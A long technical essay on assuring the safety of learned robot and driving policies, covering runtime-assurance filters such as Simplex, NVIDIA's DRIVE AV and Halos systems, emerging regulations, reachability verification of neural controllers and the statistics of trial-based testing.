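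Small failure rates also add up over many encounters. A car that avoids a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, the figure that Hu questioned, has a 63% chance of hitting at least one in 1,000 such encounters. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Commercial aviation, by comparison, uses a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. An operator would need about three billion hours without a failure to support that threshold with 95% confidence from operation alone.

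A measured failure rate can be more useful than a worst-case guarantee. If people in the building often run, a proof that covers only people walking is less informative than a failure rate measured in that building.

### The operational design domain

The sets in the guarantee come from the *operational design domain*, which Hu defines as a specification of the robot's deployment environment and failure conditions. For the corridor robot, it might require a dry floor, enough light for the cameras, a top speed of 2 m/s and people who walk no faster than 1.6 m/s. The guarantee applies only inside this domain, though the robot may still behave well outside it.

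Conditions on the starting set are easy to overlook. If somebody steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead, the robot is outside $S$, even though nobody has moved faster than allowed. The designer has to deal with doorways separately. For example, if people can appear 80 cm ahead, the robot has to slow to 1 m/s, because at that speed it needs a gap of 79 cm.

The robot also needs a way to check whether it is still inside the domain. A light sensor can detect a dark corridor, but the robot may not detect a wet floor until it brakes.

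Auto GCAS, the automatic system that pulled a military aircraft out of a dive in 2016, shows how many conditions a working system needs. It must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

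A designer can make any guarantee true by narrowing its domain to exclude every difficult case. Hu therefore asks for assurances under a *vetted* set of conditions. Somebody has to compare the written domain with the place where the robot will work, because a proof cannot establish that the two match.

### Does a blended policy inherit the game's guarantees?

Hu described blending as a promising way to combine the generalisation of foundation models with "the guarantees and properties of dynamic games". Game solvers can produce policies with guarantees, but a blended policy does not necessarily have those guarantees just because a game solver produced it.

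The solver looks for a feedback Nash equilibrium, which Lidard and colleagues define without a failure set. In the example of the two merging cars with λ = 10, there is an equilibrium in which car A usually goes first. About once in 440 meetings, A merges while B keeps its speed, and the cars crash. The strategies still form an equilibrium because neither car can lower its own cost by changing its strategy alone.

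KLGame solves a game that adds up costs over time, so fast progress can compensate for a risk. A defender of the argument could instead choose the worst-case game behind safety filters, whose solution does establish safety.

KLGame's theorem requires linear dynamics, convex quadratic costs and Gaussian reference policies, which excludes most collision avoidance. Avoiding a pillar, for example, calls for a cost that is high at the pillar and low on both sides of it, and a convex function can't have that shape. Even where the theorem applies, the equilibrium policies can't strictly guarantee safety, because they are Gaussian and give some probability to every range of moves, including those that end in a wall.

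Real traffic does not meet these conditions, so the solver returns only an approximate equilibrium. The robot partly compensates by measuring the state and solving the game again ten times a second, which corrects many errors before they grow. KLGame also collided less often than its reference policy in simulated traffic. These are reasons to expect better driving, but they are only empirical.

The last objection is that the blend treats safety as a cost that can be traded off, and a large enough λ outweighs any finite cost. An engineer can respond by assigning infinite cost to exactly those actions that could take the robot out of its safe set. The blended policy will then never choose one, and the guarantee holds, provided that the robot has a fallback for when the reference policy proposes only such actions.

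This response succeeds, but only because it builds a safety filter into the blend. The guarantee comes from the safe set, while the KL penalty affects the choice among actions that the filter permits. Hu's citations are consistent with this reading. He cites planners that work with a safety filter when he mentions "human-in-the-loop safety guarantees", and he cites KLGame only for the blending.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

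The other argument is that a verified filter makes any policy safe, so nobody needs to verify the network. Engineers used this reasoning in the 1990s to upgrade control software without shutting down the equipment. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why the usual method of protection, running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote, made upgrades difficult. The old copies would outvote an upgraded minority, and a single bug in an upgraded majority could bring down the system.

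Their alternative, the *Simplex architecture*, allows two controllers to behave differently as long as both meet the safety requirements. They compared this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which work differently from the pressurised cabin but also keep passengers alive.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to illustrate the principle, which Sha calls "using simplicity to control complexity". An engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct, and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The system is provably correct with any fast sorter, including a person.

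Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still recover after a command. This is easier than checking whether the command is correct, which a robot controller cannot do in the way that a program can check whether a list is in order. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, and its secondary controller used Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

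*Runtime assurance* is the general term for such systems, including both Simplex switches and smoother filters. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller. This is a large advantage if the main controller is a VLA that its developer keeps retraining.

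In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used Simplex to protect a mobile robot whose path-tracking controller was trained by behavioural cloning. Simplex kept the robot safe when they injected faults. They note that the learned controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the backup controller. Their system therefore has several backup controllers and calculates the safe region for the current context.

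The problem is harder for a robot than in the sorting example. A list does not change while the program checks it, the check is exact, and after a failure the original list is still available to sort. A robot's filter must rely on estimates of a changing world, and it cannot undo a collision.

### Does a verified filter make any policy safe?

Hobbs and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that an assured filter keeps the entire system safe for all time, regardless of the main controller. The induction proof supports this, so any weakness must be in the proof's premises.

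#### The failure set covers the real harms

A filter that only prevents collisions will not stop a robot from pouring boiling water into a thin plastic cup. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly points out that most existing filters for vehicles deal with collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible, but that a sequence of individually safe commands can leave a vehicle unable to complete its mission.

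Adding more failures to the set helps, but an engineer cannot just run a separate filter for each hazard. Suppose a person stands in front of the corridor robot and a heavy cart is following close behind. The robot could avoid the person by stopping or avoid the cart by continuing, but it cannot do both. There may be far fewer states that are safe from both hazards than states that are safe from each one separately, so the engineer has to calculate the safe states for both hazards together. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same conflict in aircraft with separate recovery systems. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace.

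Adding failures also covers only the harms that someone thought of. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether it meets the user's needs. After verifying a filter, they still have to validate the complete robot.

#### The error in the measured state is bounded

Sha and colleagues first developed Simplex for upgrading feedback control and radar systems, and assumed the controllers could observe the state of the equipment. A kitchen robot, however, has to estimate positions from images. In tests, filters for VLAs have failed to prevent some collisions because of perception errors.

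If the error has a known limit, an engineer can include it in $D$ or add it to the required gap, and the proof still works. But if a neural network overlooks a person, that person is missing from the estimated state, and no reasonable margin covers the error. A filter that depends on learned perception therefore moves the verification problem from the network that chooses actions to the network that finds people.

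The best answer is to give the filter simpler sensing. A laser scanner can measure the distance to anything solid in its path without recognising what it is. This is enough to prevent many collisions, but not to detect that a cup is about to spill. The filter also has to check its inputs. Auto GCAS does this because a faulty navigation signal could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

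#### The dynamics and people stay within the bounds

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model. In the tugging test, for example, the four-legged robot with the gameplay filter fell only when the force exceeded the limit used in training.

A designer can widen the bounds, which reduces performance, or monitor for violations, which can make an injury less severe but does not restore the guarantee. If the corridor robot sees someone running towards it at 5 m/s, it can start braking immediately, even though its guarantee covers only walkers. If the runner is 3 m away, the robot cannot stop before contact, but braking reduces its speed at contact from 2 m/s to about 0.5 m/s.

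#### A fallback always exists

Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use a fallback without verifying it as thoroughly as the rest of the filter. Before the robot takes an action, a program of any kind, even a neural network, proposes a recovery path from the state that action would lead to. A simple monitor checks that this path avoids failure and ends somewhere the robot can stay safely. If the program later fails to find a new path, the robot follows the last one that passed the check. The robot therefore always has a fallback, as long as it had one at the start.

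This reply is strong for a known environment. In a changing one, somebody may move a chair into a stored path and make it unsafe, unless the monitor allowed for that in advance. Some robots also lack the simple resting state of a wheeled robot, which can just stop. A humanoid falls over if it switches off its motors. Work on several VLA filters has also shown that sometimes no available command satisfies every constraint.

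#### The filter answers in time

The corridor robot loses 36 cm of room with every extra tenth of a second of delay, so a filter that takes seconds to find a safe alternative, as Bolla's did, would be far too slow.

The sorting example suggests setting a deadline and using the fallback whenever the check misses it. Sha adds that engineers must verify that the simple component always gets its computing time and that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt it. Running the filter on separate hardware achieves much of this. This is probably the easiest of the five premises to secure, because it concerns computers rather than people or the robot's surroundings.

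#### Whether the network still matters

The argument therefore supports a limited conclusion, that engineers can rule out the failures in $F$ without verifying the network if all five premises hold. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

Suppose one of the premises fails in one encounter in a thousand. If the policy proposes something dangerous in one encounter in a hundred, and the two events are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 encounters. A policy that always relies on the filter to stop it would cause harm once in a thousand. The events may well be linked. A dark room makes it harder for both the policy and the filter to detect a person, so the true rate for the better policy would lie between these figures. A policy that rarely triggers the filter also avoids the unfamiliar states that interventions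 create.

### NVIDIA's dual-stack driving software

NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end AI system for the core driving and runs a classical safety system in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA's product page, the AI system runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car with the software. It offers "enhanced level 2" driver assistance, so a human driver must supervise it and serves as an additional safeguard.

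A guarantee depends on how the car chooses between the two systems. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq as saying that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's. *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a blog post by the software company Spyrosoft, adds that a mathematically defined rule, the Safety Force Field, sets a hard outer limit.

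Choosing between two paths on safety and comfort trades one against the other, and the car can still crash if both paths are bad. A hard limit on all paths, by contrast, would be a safety filter in the sense of the guarantee. NVIDIA's descriptions of DRIVE AV do not give the starting set, the bounds on other road users or the failure set, so outsiders cannot check what the limit would guarantee.

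Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent vehicle safety programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025 among 49 models. Euro NCAP assesses crash protection and driver-assistance features such as emergency braking and lane keeping. The result is good evidence about those features, but it does not test the claim that the classical system would catch the AI's mistakes in city traffic.

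Kani, an NVIDIA executive, also lists a cybersecurity certificate from the testing company TÜV SÜD for NVIDIA's engineering processes, and an assessment by TÜV Rheinland of DRIVE AV against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. Both matter for building a reliable filter, but they don't establish that a car combining Alpamayo with such a filter stays out of a stated failure set whatever Alpamayo proposes.

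### Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA (2026) announced a similar safety system for robots, *Halos for Robotics*, on 22 June. It includes a computer called IGX Thor, an operating system and example safety applications. The first user is Agility, which is building parts of it into the system that detects people around its humanoid robot, Digit.

The hardware addresses Sha's requirements fairly directly. NVIDIA says IGX Thor has a "functional safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. A fault in the AI software should therefore not stop the safety logic from running. The island is designed for the third of four integrity levels in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. For a function in continuous use, that level permits less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. This limit applies to faults in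 the safety system, not to how often a neural network overlooks a worker.

Such an oversight could matter a great deal in NVIDIA's main example, an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's onboard sensors wrongly register cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. To avoid this, cameras around the loading area feed an AI system that looks for people. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the system detects nobody in the area, a program on the safety island switches off the forklift's onboard protection. The program switches it back on when somebody enters.

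This reverses the roles in Simplex, where a simple system restrains a complex one. Here, a neural network's output determines when the simpler protection is off. If the network fails to detect a worker, the forklift may be running without its own safeguards.

NVIDIA's main safeguard is a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, such as those taken after a light fails. When it finds a problem, the system turns the onboard protection back on. The monitor does not obviously help if the network fails to detect a person in an ordinary, well-lit image. Another component forwards only events detected with high confidence and discards late ones. If a developer applies those rules to sightings of people, the system could discard an uncertain sighting when the cautious response would be to stop. Developers can change this logic, so an installation's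 safety depends partly on how they configure it.

NVIDIA's technical account says that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension", but it doesn't report how often the system overlooks workers or any measured gain in loading speed. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept, which comes before certifying a forklift at work in a warehouse. At the June launch, it was still inspecting whether the main components were ready for certification, and the software was in early access.

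NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly. A US body has accredited the laboratory, and other companies issue the final certificates. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page refers readers to the third-party documents for the exact scope of any certificate.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules for vehicles or machines requires proof that a learned controller can never fail. The UN adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management throughout the system's life and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also monitor vehicles in service, record data and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars,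 says UN* (2026). The same article reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

The manufacturer makes its argument in a *safety case*, a structured set of claims and evidence. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could include a proof about a safety filter in its safety case, but an assessor would have to examine the proof's premises. "No unreasonable risk" is a weaker standard than "never enters the failure set", and it allows statistical evidence.

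The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the UN rules on automated driving the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. Countries may also add their own requirements. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing more detailed mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which drive without constant human supervision under stated conditions.

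Aviation has come closest to adopting the filter argument. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes how to use runtime assurance to limit a complex controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first version was based on Simplex, and the second allows for other kinds of filter.

For robots, NVIDIA's list includes IEC 61508, ISO 13849 on machine control systems, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI in safety functions. TR 5469 is a technical report, which offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. A more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation when Halos launched. NVIDIA helps lead the work on both IEC 61508 and TS 22440, so it is helping to write the standards by which others will judge its products.

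The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers learned safety functions directly. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but six high-risk categories require an outside assessor (Baker McKenzie, 2025). According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or it could also cover networks whose parameters are fixed after training, which are much more common.

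The wording also gives the division between policy and filter legal importance. On a plain reading, a VLA that only proposes actions does not ensure a safety function if a separate conventional filter does. But a neural network that detects people for the filter is part of the safety function, and whether it needs an outside assessor may depend on what "self-evolving" means.

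## Proving properties of a learned controller in its feedback loop

A safety filter can rule out some failures without anyone analysing the policy behind it. Analysing networks is still useful, because the fallback controller is often a network too, and a policy that is provably safe in most situations needs the filter only in the rest. But proving properties of a network in a feedback loop is harder than proving properties of the network alone, because each output changes the next input.

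### Enclosing the possible states

The main method is *reachability analysis*, which follows a whole set of starting states at once instead of simulating them one by one. Let $\mathcal{R}_t$ be the set of states the robot could be in at step $t$, and let $f_\pi$ be the combined effect of the network and the dynamics over one step. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = f_\pi(\mathcal{R}_t).$$

If none of these reachable sets contains a failure, the robot cannot fail before the last step. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the computer encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid. It bounds the network's output over this enclosure, combines the bounds with the dynamics to enclose the next states, and repeats. The proof is complete if no enclosure overlaps the failure set. An overlap is inconclusive, because the robot may never reach the overlapping states.

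Suppose a delivery robot is $x$ cm from the centre line of a corridor. Its network steers by $u=-0.5x$ and the next offset is $x+u$, so the offset halves at every step. The robot starts within 10 cm of the centre and hits a wall at 100 cm. A crude tool bounds $x$ and $u$ separately, which ignores the fact that the robot steers left when it is on the right. It adds the range of $x$, −10 to 10, to the range of $u$, −5 to 5, and gets −15 to 15 for the next offset.

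| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True largest offset (cm) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Crude enclosure (cm) | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 51 | 76 | 114 |
| Enclosure with linear bounds (cm) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

After six steps, the crude enclosure includes both walls, even though the robot is within 2 mm of the centre. Better tools bound the network's output by linear functions of the state, here $-0.5x\pm1$, which preserves how steering depends on offset. The last row shows the result.

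Linear bounds become looser as the enclosure widens, because the network's output departs further from a straight line over a wider range. If the slack were 60% of the enclosure's half-width instead of 1 cm, the enclosure would grow by 10% per step and reach the walls at step 25. The shape of the enclosure can also add error. Enclosing a square turned by 45° requires an upright box 1.4 times as wide, and turning that box by another 45° requires a new box twice as wide as the original square.

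### Reach-SDP

An early method for the whole loop came from Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*. It turns each step into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The networks consist of neurons that compute $y=\max(0,x)$. Every such neuron satisfies $y\ge x$, $y\ge0$ and $y^2=xy$, and the method combines these conditions, with adjustable weights, into one matrix inequality:

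$$M_{\text{in}} + M_{\text{net}} + M_{\text{out}} \preceq 0.$$

Each matrix represents a quadratic expression in the state and the neurons' outputs, and the inequality means that the three expressions never add up to more than zero. The first is zero or positive for every state in the current enclosure, and the second is for all values the network can produce. The third must therefore be zero or negative, which means that the next state lies in the new enclosure. The program searches for the weights that make this enclosure smallest.

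In the larger of two examples, a network with two layers of 32 neurons, or about 1,400 parameters, steers a simulated drone with six state variables. Hu and colleagues proved that the drone reaches a target region after ten steps, or one second, from every starting position within 5 cm of a given point. The proof cannot include the speed limit of 1 m/s along each axis that they also list, because the drone starts almost at rest along one axis and has to cover at least 1.15 m along it in that second.

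The method requires linear dynamics. A follow-up, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), replaced the semidefinite program with a linear program, which scales better. It also divided the starting set into smaller pieces to tighten the estimate of the reachable set.

### The size of network that current tools can handle

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a newer tool that also handles nonlinear dynamics. It can carry linear bounds through all the steps in a single calculation. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem and bounds each part again. It splits either by halving the range of a state variable or by treating a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately.

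The comparison covered six tools on 12 standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The required property holds in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those. The table shows some of the problems, with parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

| System | State variables | Parameters | Steps | CLIPPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 1,800 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 s |
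| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 21,000 | 20 | Proved in 0.7 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 4,600 | 30 | Proved in 865 s |
| Drone | 12 | 9,300 | 50 | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 68,000 | 40 | Inconclusive |

None of the other tools solved the last two problems either. The drone's network is less than half the size of the cart's, so the number of parameters isn't all that makes a problem difficult. The drone has three times as many state variables, a longer horizon and a wide range of starting states. Training also matters, since a second network for the obstacle problem, the same size but trained to withstand disturbed inputs, took 106 seconds to verify instead of 865.

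The largest network in a completed proof thus had about 21,000 parameters. The VLA π0.7 has about five billion, roughly 240,000 times as many. π0.7 controls most of its robots at 50 actions a second, so a 50-step horizon would cover one second of movement.

Tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists test networks with up to 138 million parameters, although a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved its problems. The largest is an image classifier, for which the tools must determine whether limited changes to the pixels of a particular image can change its label. Verifying a robot's controller in its feedback loop would require covering every image the robot might see and the consequences of every action.

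One of the competition's benchmarks uses vision transformers, which resemble the main part of a VLA more closely, but its two networks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the benchmark's developers cut the networks to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

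### What blocks the method for a vision-language-action model

A network with fixed parameters is a mathematical function, so a large enough computation could in principle settle whether a claim about it is true. At scale, though, the computation required may be prohibitive. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, note that verifying a network is NP-complete in general, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that reachability analysis also becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. It tries to reduce this problem by also analysing reachability backwards.

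Better software will help somewhat, and AI is making it easier to write. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, was written in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. But closing a five-order-of-magnitude gap probably requires using a different kind of network or asking a different question.

Camera images are a fundamental obstacle, because a proof needs a defined set of inputs and there is no workable way to describe the set of possible images. Reachability analysis also needs an equation for how the image changes when the robot moves. Researchers can replace the camera with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a network with just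 four inputs, which tools can analyse. A proof then covers every image the generator can draw, but only measurements can show how well those images match a real camera's.

Random sampling mostly adds computation. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws several action chunks and picks the most promising, which is ranking rather than proof. A proof can treat the noise as an extra input. If a chunk has 50 actions of 14 numbers each, the noise has 700 values. Redrawing any value more than six standard deviations from zero would bound the noise and affect about one chunk in 700,000. But the proof would still have to hold for every remaining draw, however unlikely, and follow the network through every denoising pass.

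Action chunks reduce the computation, because the network runs once for 25 actions instead of 25 times. But without feedback within a chunk, the enclosure can't shrink. If a disturbance can push the corridor robot 1 cm sideways at each step, steering at every step keeps the offset to about 2 cm, but the enclosure grows by 25 cm over 25 steps without steering. A more precise calculation can't remove this growth, because the robot really could drift that far. The engineer can only shorten the chunks or reduce the disturbance.

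When a robot takes instructions in language, the difficulty of verifying it depends on the property to be proved. The possible instructions form a well-defined but enormous set, since 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give $10^{80}$ combinations. For a proof that the robot never moves fast near a person, whatever the instruction, the only obstacle language adds is the amount of computation needed. Proving that the robot does what "tidy up carefully" means is impossible until somebody defines the phrase precisely, and different users may want different definitions.

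### Verifying a small part of the policy

Corsi and colleagues avoid most of these obstacles by changing the policy's design. In their system, FEARL, a large model processes the images and the instruction and outputs only a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network takes this list, together with readings from simple safety sensors, and computes the action. This network has two layers of 32 neurons, like the drone controller in the Reach-SDP example.

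Engineers then verify the small network for every list the large model could send. A typical property is that the robot never drives forward when the distance sensor detects an obstacle just ahead. If verified, this property would hold even if the large model completely misread the scene. In one experiment, the large model was SmolVLA, a compact VLA, and the safety sensor measured distance in 11 directions. Wherever verification fails, a runtime shield checks the action instead. The shielded robots had no safety violations in any of the test environments.

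The property concerns a single decision, so the engineer still has to show that obeying it at every step keeps the robot safe. The verification tool also works by sampling, so it guarantees only with high confidence that violations make up at most a fraction $\rho$ of the certified region's volume. A robot may spend most of its time in a small part of that region, which raises the bound on how often it violates the property. For example, the small network in the SmolVLA experiment has 27 inputs. If the robot used only half the range of each, it would stay within one part in 134 million of the volume. Even with $\rho$ at 0.1%, the bound would then exceed 100%.

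### Stability of diffusion policies

Other proofs cover generative policies themselves, but for much simpler systems. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, asked when a diffusion policy keeps a system stable, meaning that deviations from the target die out. They assume linear dynamics $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, an expert who follows a linear rule $u=-Kx$, and demonstrated actions that are normally distributed around this rule with standard deviation $\sigma$.

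In their scheme, the robot does not wait for denoising to finish. It acts continuously while denoising pulls its current action towards the expert's. With one state variable and $A>0$, so that deviations grow if nobody intervenes, the system is stable if the expert is stable and

$$\frac{g^2\alpha}{\sigma^2} > A,$$

where $g$ is the diffusion coefficient and $\alpha$ is the speed of denoising relative to the physical system. The left side is the strength of the pull, which has to outpace the growth of the deviation. More consistent demonstrations make it stronger. With $A=2$ and $g=\alpha=1$, for example, $\sigma$ has to be below 0.71.

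Lauzier and colleagues also state a condition for several dimensions, but meeting it does not guarantee stability. Suppose a robot on a flat floor moves at the commanded velocity, and the expert steers it along a spiral into the target, moving sideways twice as fast as inwards. With $\sigma=g=\alpha=1$ the condition holds, yet solving the paper's equations gives a deviation that grows by about 39% per unit of time. The learned action lags behind the expert's, which turns the inward spiral into an outward one.

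Even the one-dimensional result omits the random noise in denoising, and the researchers leave noise, nonlinear systems and camera images to future work. Stability also does not imply safety, because a robot can hit a person on the way to its target and still settle there.

### Temporal rules for black-box policies

If nobody can analyse the network, an inspector can still state precisely what it must do and check recordings of its behaviour. Many requirements concern the order and duration of events, so the inspector needs a language that can express time. *Signal temporal logic* combines measurements with operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually"). Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, use it for rules such as

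$$\mathbf{G}\big(d<0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,50]}\; d\ge 0.5\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. Whenever the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle, it has to move away within 50 time steps. Passing close by is allowed but lingering is not, a distinction that a plain distance limit cannot make.

The logic also gives each recording a *robustness* score, which is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it. A robot that hovers 0.4 m from an obstacle for 60 steps scores −0.1 on this rule. ROVER reports the average score, the worst score and the average among recordings that broke the rule. A regulator uses these to tell the designer which behaviour to improve, and the designer retrains the policy.

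Sakano and colleagues tried this with two policies trained by trial and error, one for the video game Mario Kart and one for a small simulated wheeled robot. They recorded 100 runs of each policy before and after retraining. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied each rule.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay on the track or return quickly | 8% | 99% |
| Game: keep to the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
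| Game: finish a sharp turn before accelerating | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: do not linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

The average gain in the table is 39.5 percentage points. The paper reports 43.8, apparently because it counts the gain on sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27. It also reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving on a physical robot, but it doesn't give the number of physical runs, and the 27% matches the simulated result.

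These results are empirical and cover only the recorded runs. A single violation proves that the policy can break the rule, but 100 runs without one would not prove that it never does. The game runs all used the same track and conditions, so they varied only because the policy is random. A high pass rate can also hide severe failures. After retraining, the one run that broke the track rule scored −19, as bad as the worst run before retraining. The ROVER paper states that the method does not address coverage or rare events.

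Manganaris and colleagues describe two other ways to use such rules. *Model checking* explores every possible run of a simplified, discrete model and can prove that a rule always holds. *Falsification* searches for a run that breaks the rule. It is better at finding faults than checking ordinary recordings, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the rule always holds.

### Checking a short stretch at runtime

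Much of the difficulty of reachability analysis comes from covering every starting state over a long horizon in advance. Hu's proposed runtime check of the fallback network, based on Reach-SDP, only has to cover a short horizon from the state the robot has just measured. In the corridor example, the crude enclosure reaches the walls at step 6 if it starts with a half-width of 10 cm, but not until step 12 if it starts with 1 cm. By then the robot will have taken a new measurement and restarted the check.

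The calculation can leave out the VLA's network, because a generated action chunk is a fixed list of commands, whichever image, instruction or random noise produced it. The computer only has to propagate the enclosure through the dynamics for the chunk's 15 or 25 actions and check that the fallback could still take over at the end. This relies on the measured state and on assumed limits to what people nearby will do. If the fallback is a network, the computer has to analyse it too, but that network can be small.

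The check has to finish before the robot needs its next chunk, which with π0.7 is every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds for the car-following problem and more than 14 minutes for the harder obstacle problem, so the check is currently feasible only for simple fallback networks.

With only a runtime check, an engineer also can't know in advance how often the check will reject the policy's actions. Corsi and colleagues argue for verification before deployment for this reason, since a robot can be perfectly safe but useless if its filter keeps stopping it. Without an advance proof, the engineer has to estimate the rejection rate from trials.

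## Testing black-box policies with trials, simulators and world models

When engineers can't prove that a policy has a property, they have to run the policy and count its failures. Trials don't require access to the policy's neural network or a mathematical model of how a scene produces camera images, and they test the whole robot, including its sensors and motors. They support only statistical claims, whose strength depends on how many trials the engineers run and how they choose them.

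### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, this chance is at most $0.999^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the engineer has to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2.$$

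The claim therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 95% is a property of the test, not the probability that the robot meets the claim. A robot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass at most 5% of the time.

Good robots can also fail this test. A robot with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The engineer can allow one failure, but has to decide this beforehand and run about 4,740 trials instead.

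These numbers are large for robotics. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that 2,500 runs of OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, 2,995 trials would take about 120 hours.

Most studies run far fewer trials and see some failures. For these, statisticians use the Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of success rates reasonably consistent with the observed count. If a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so its true failure rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 22%. For a 90% success rate in larger tests, NVIDIA gives intervals of 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 trials and 88.0% to 91.8% with 1,030. Running nearly fifteen times as many trials makes the interval about a quarter as wide.

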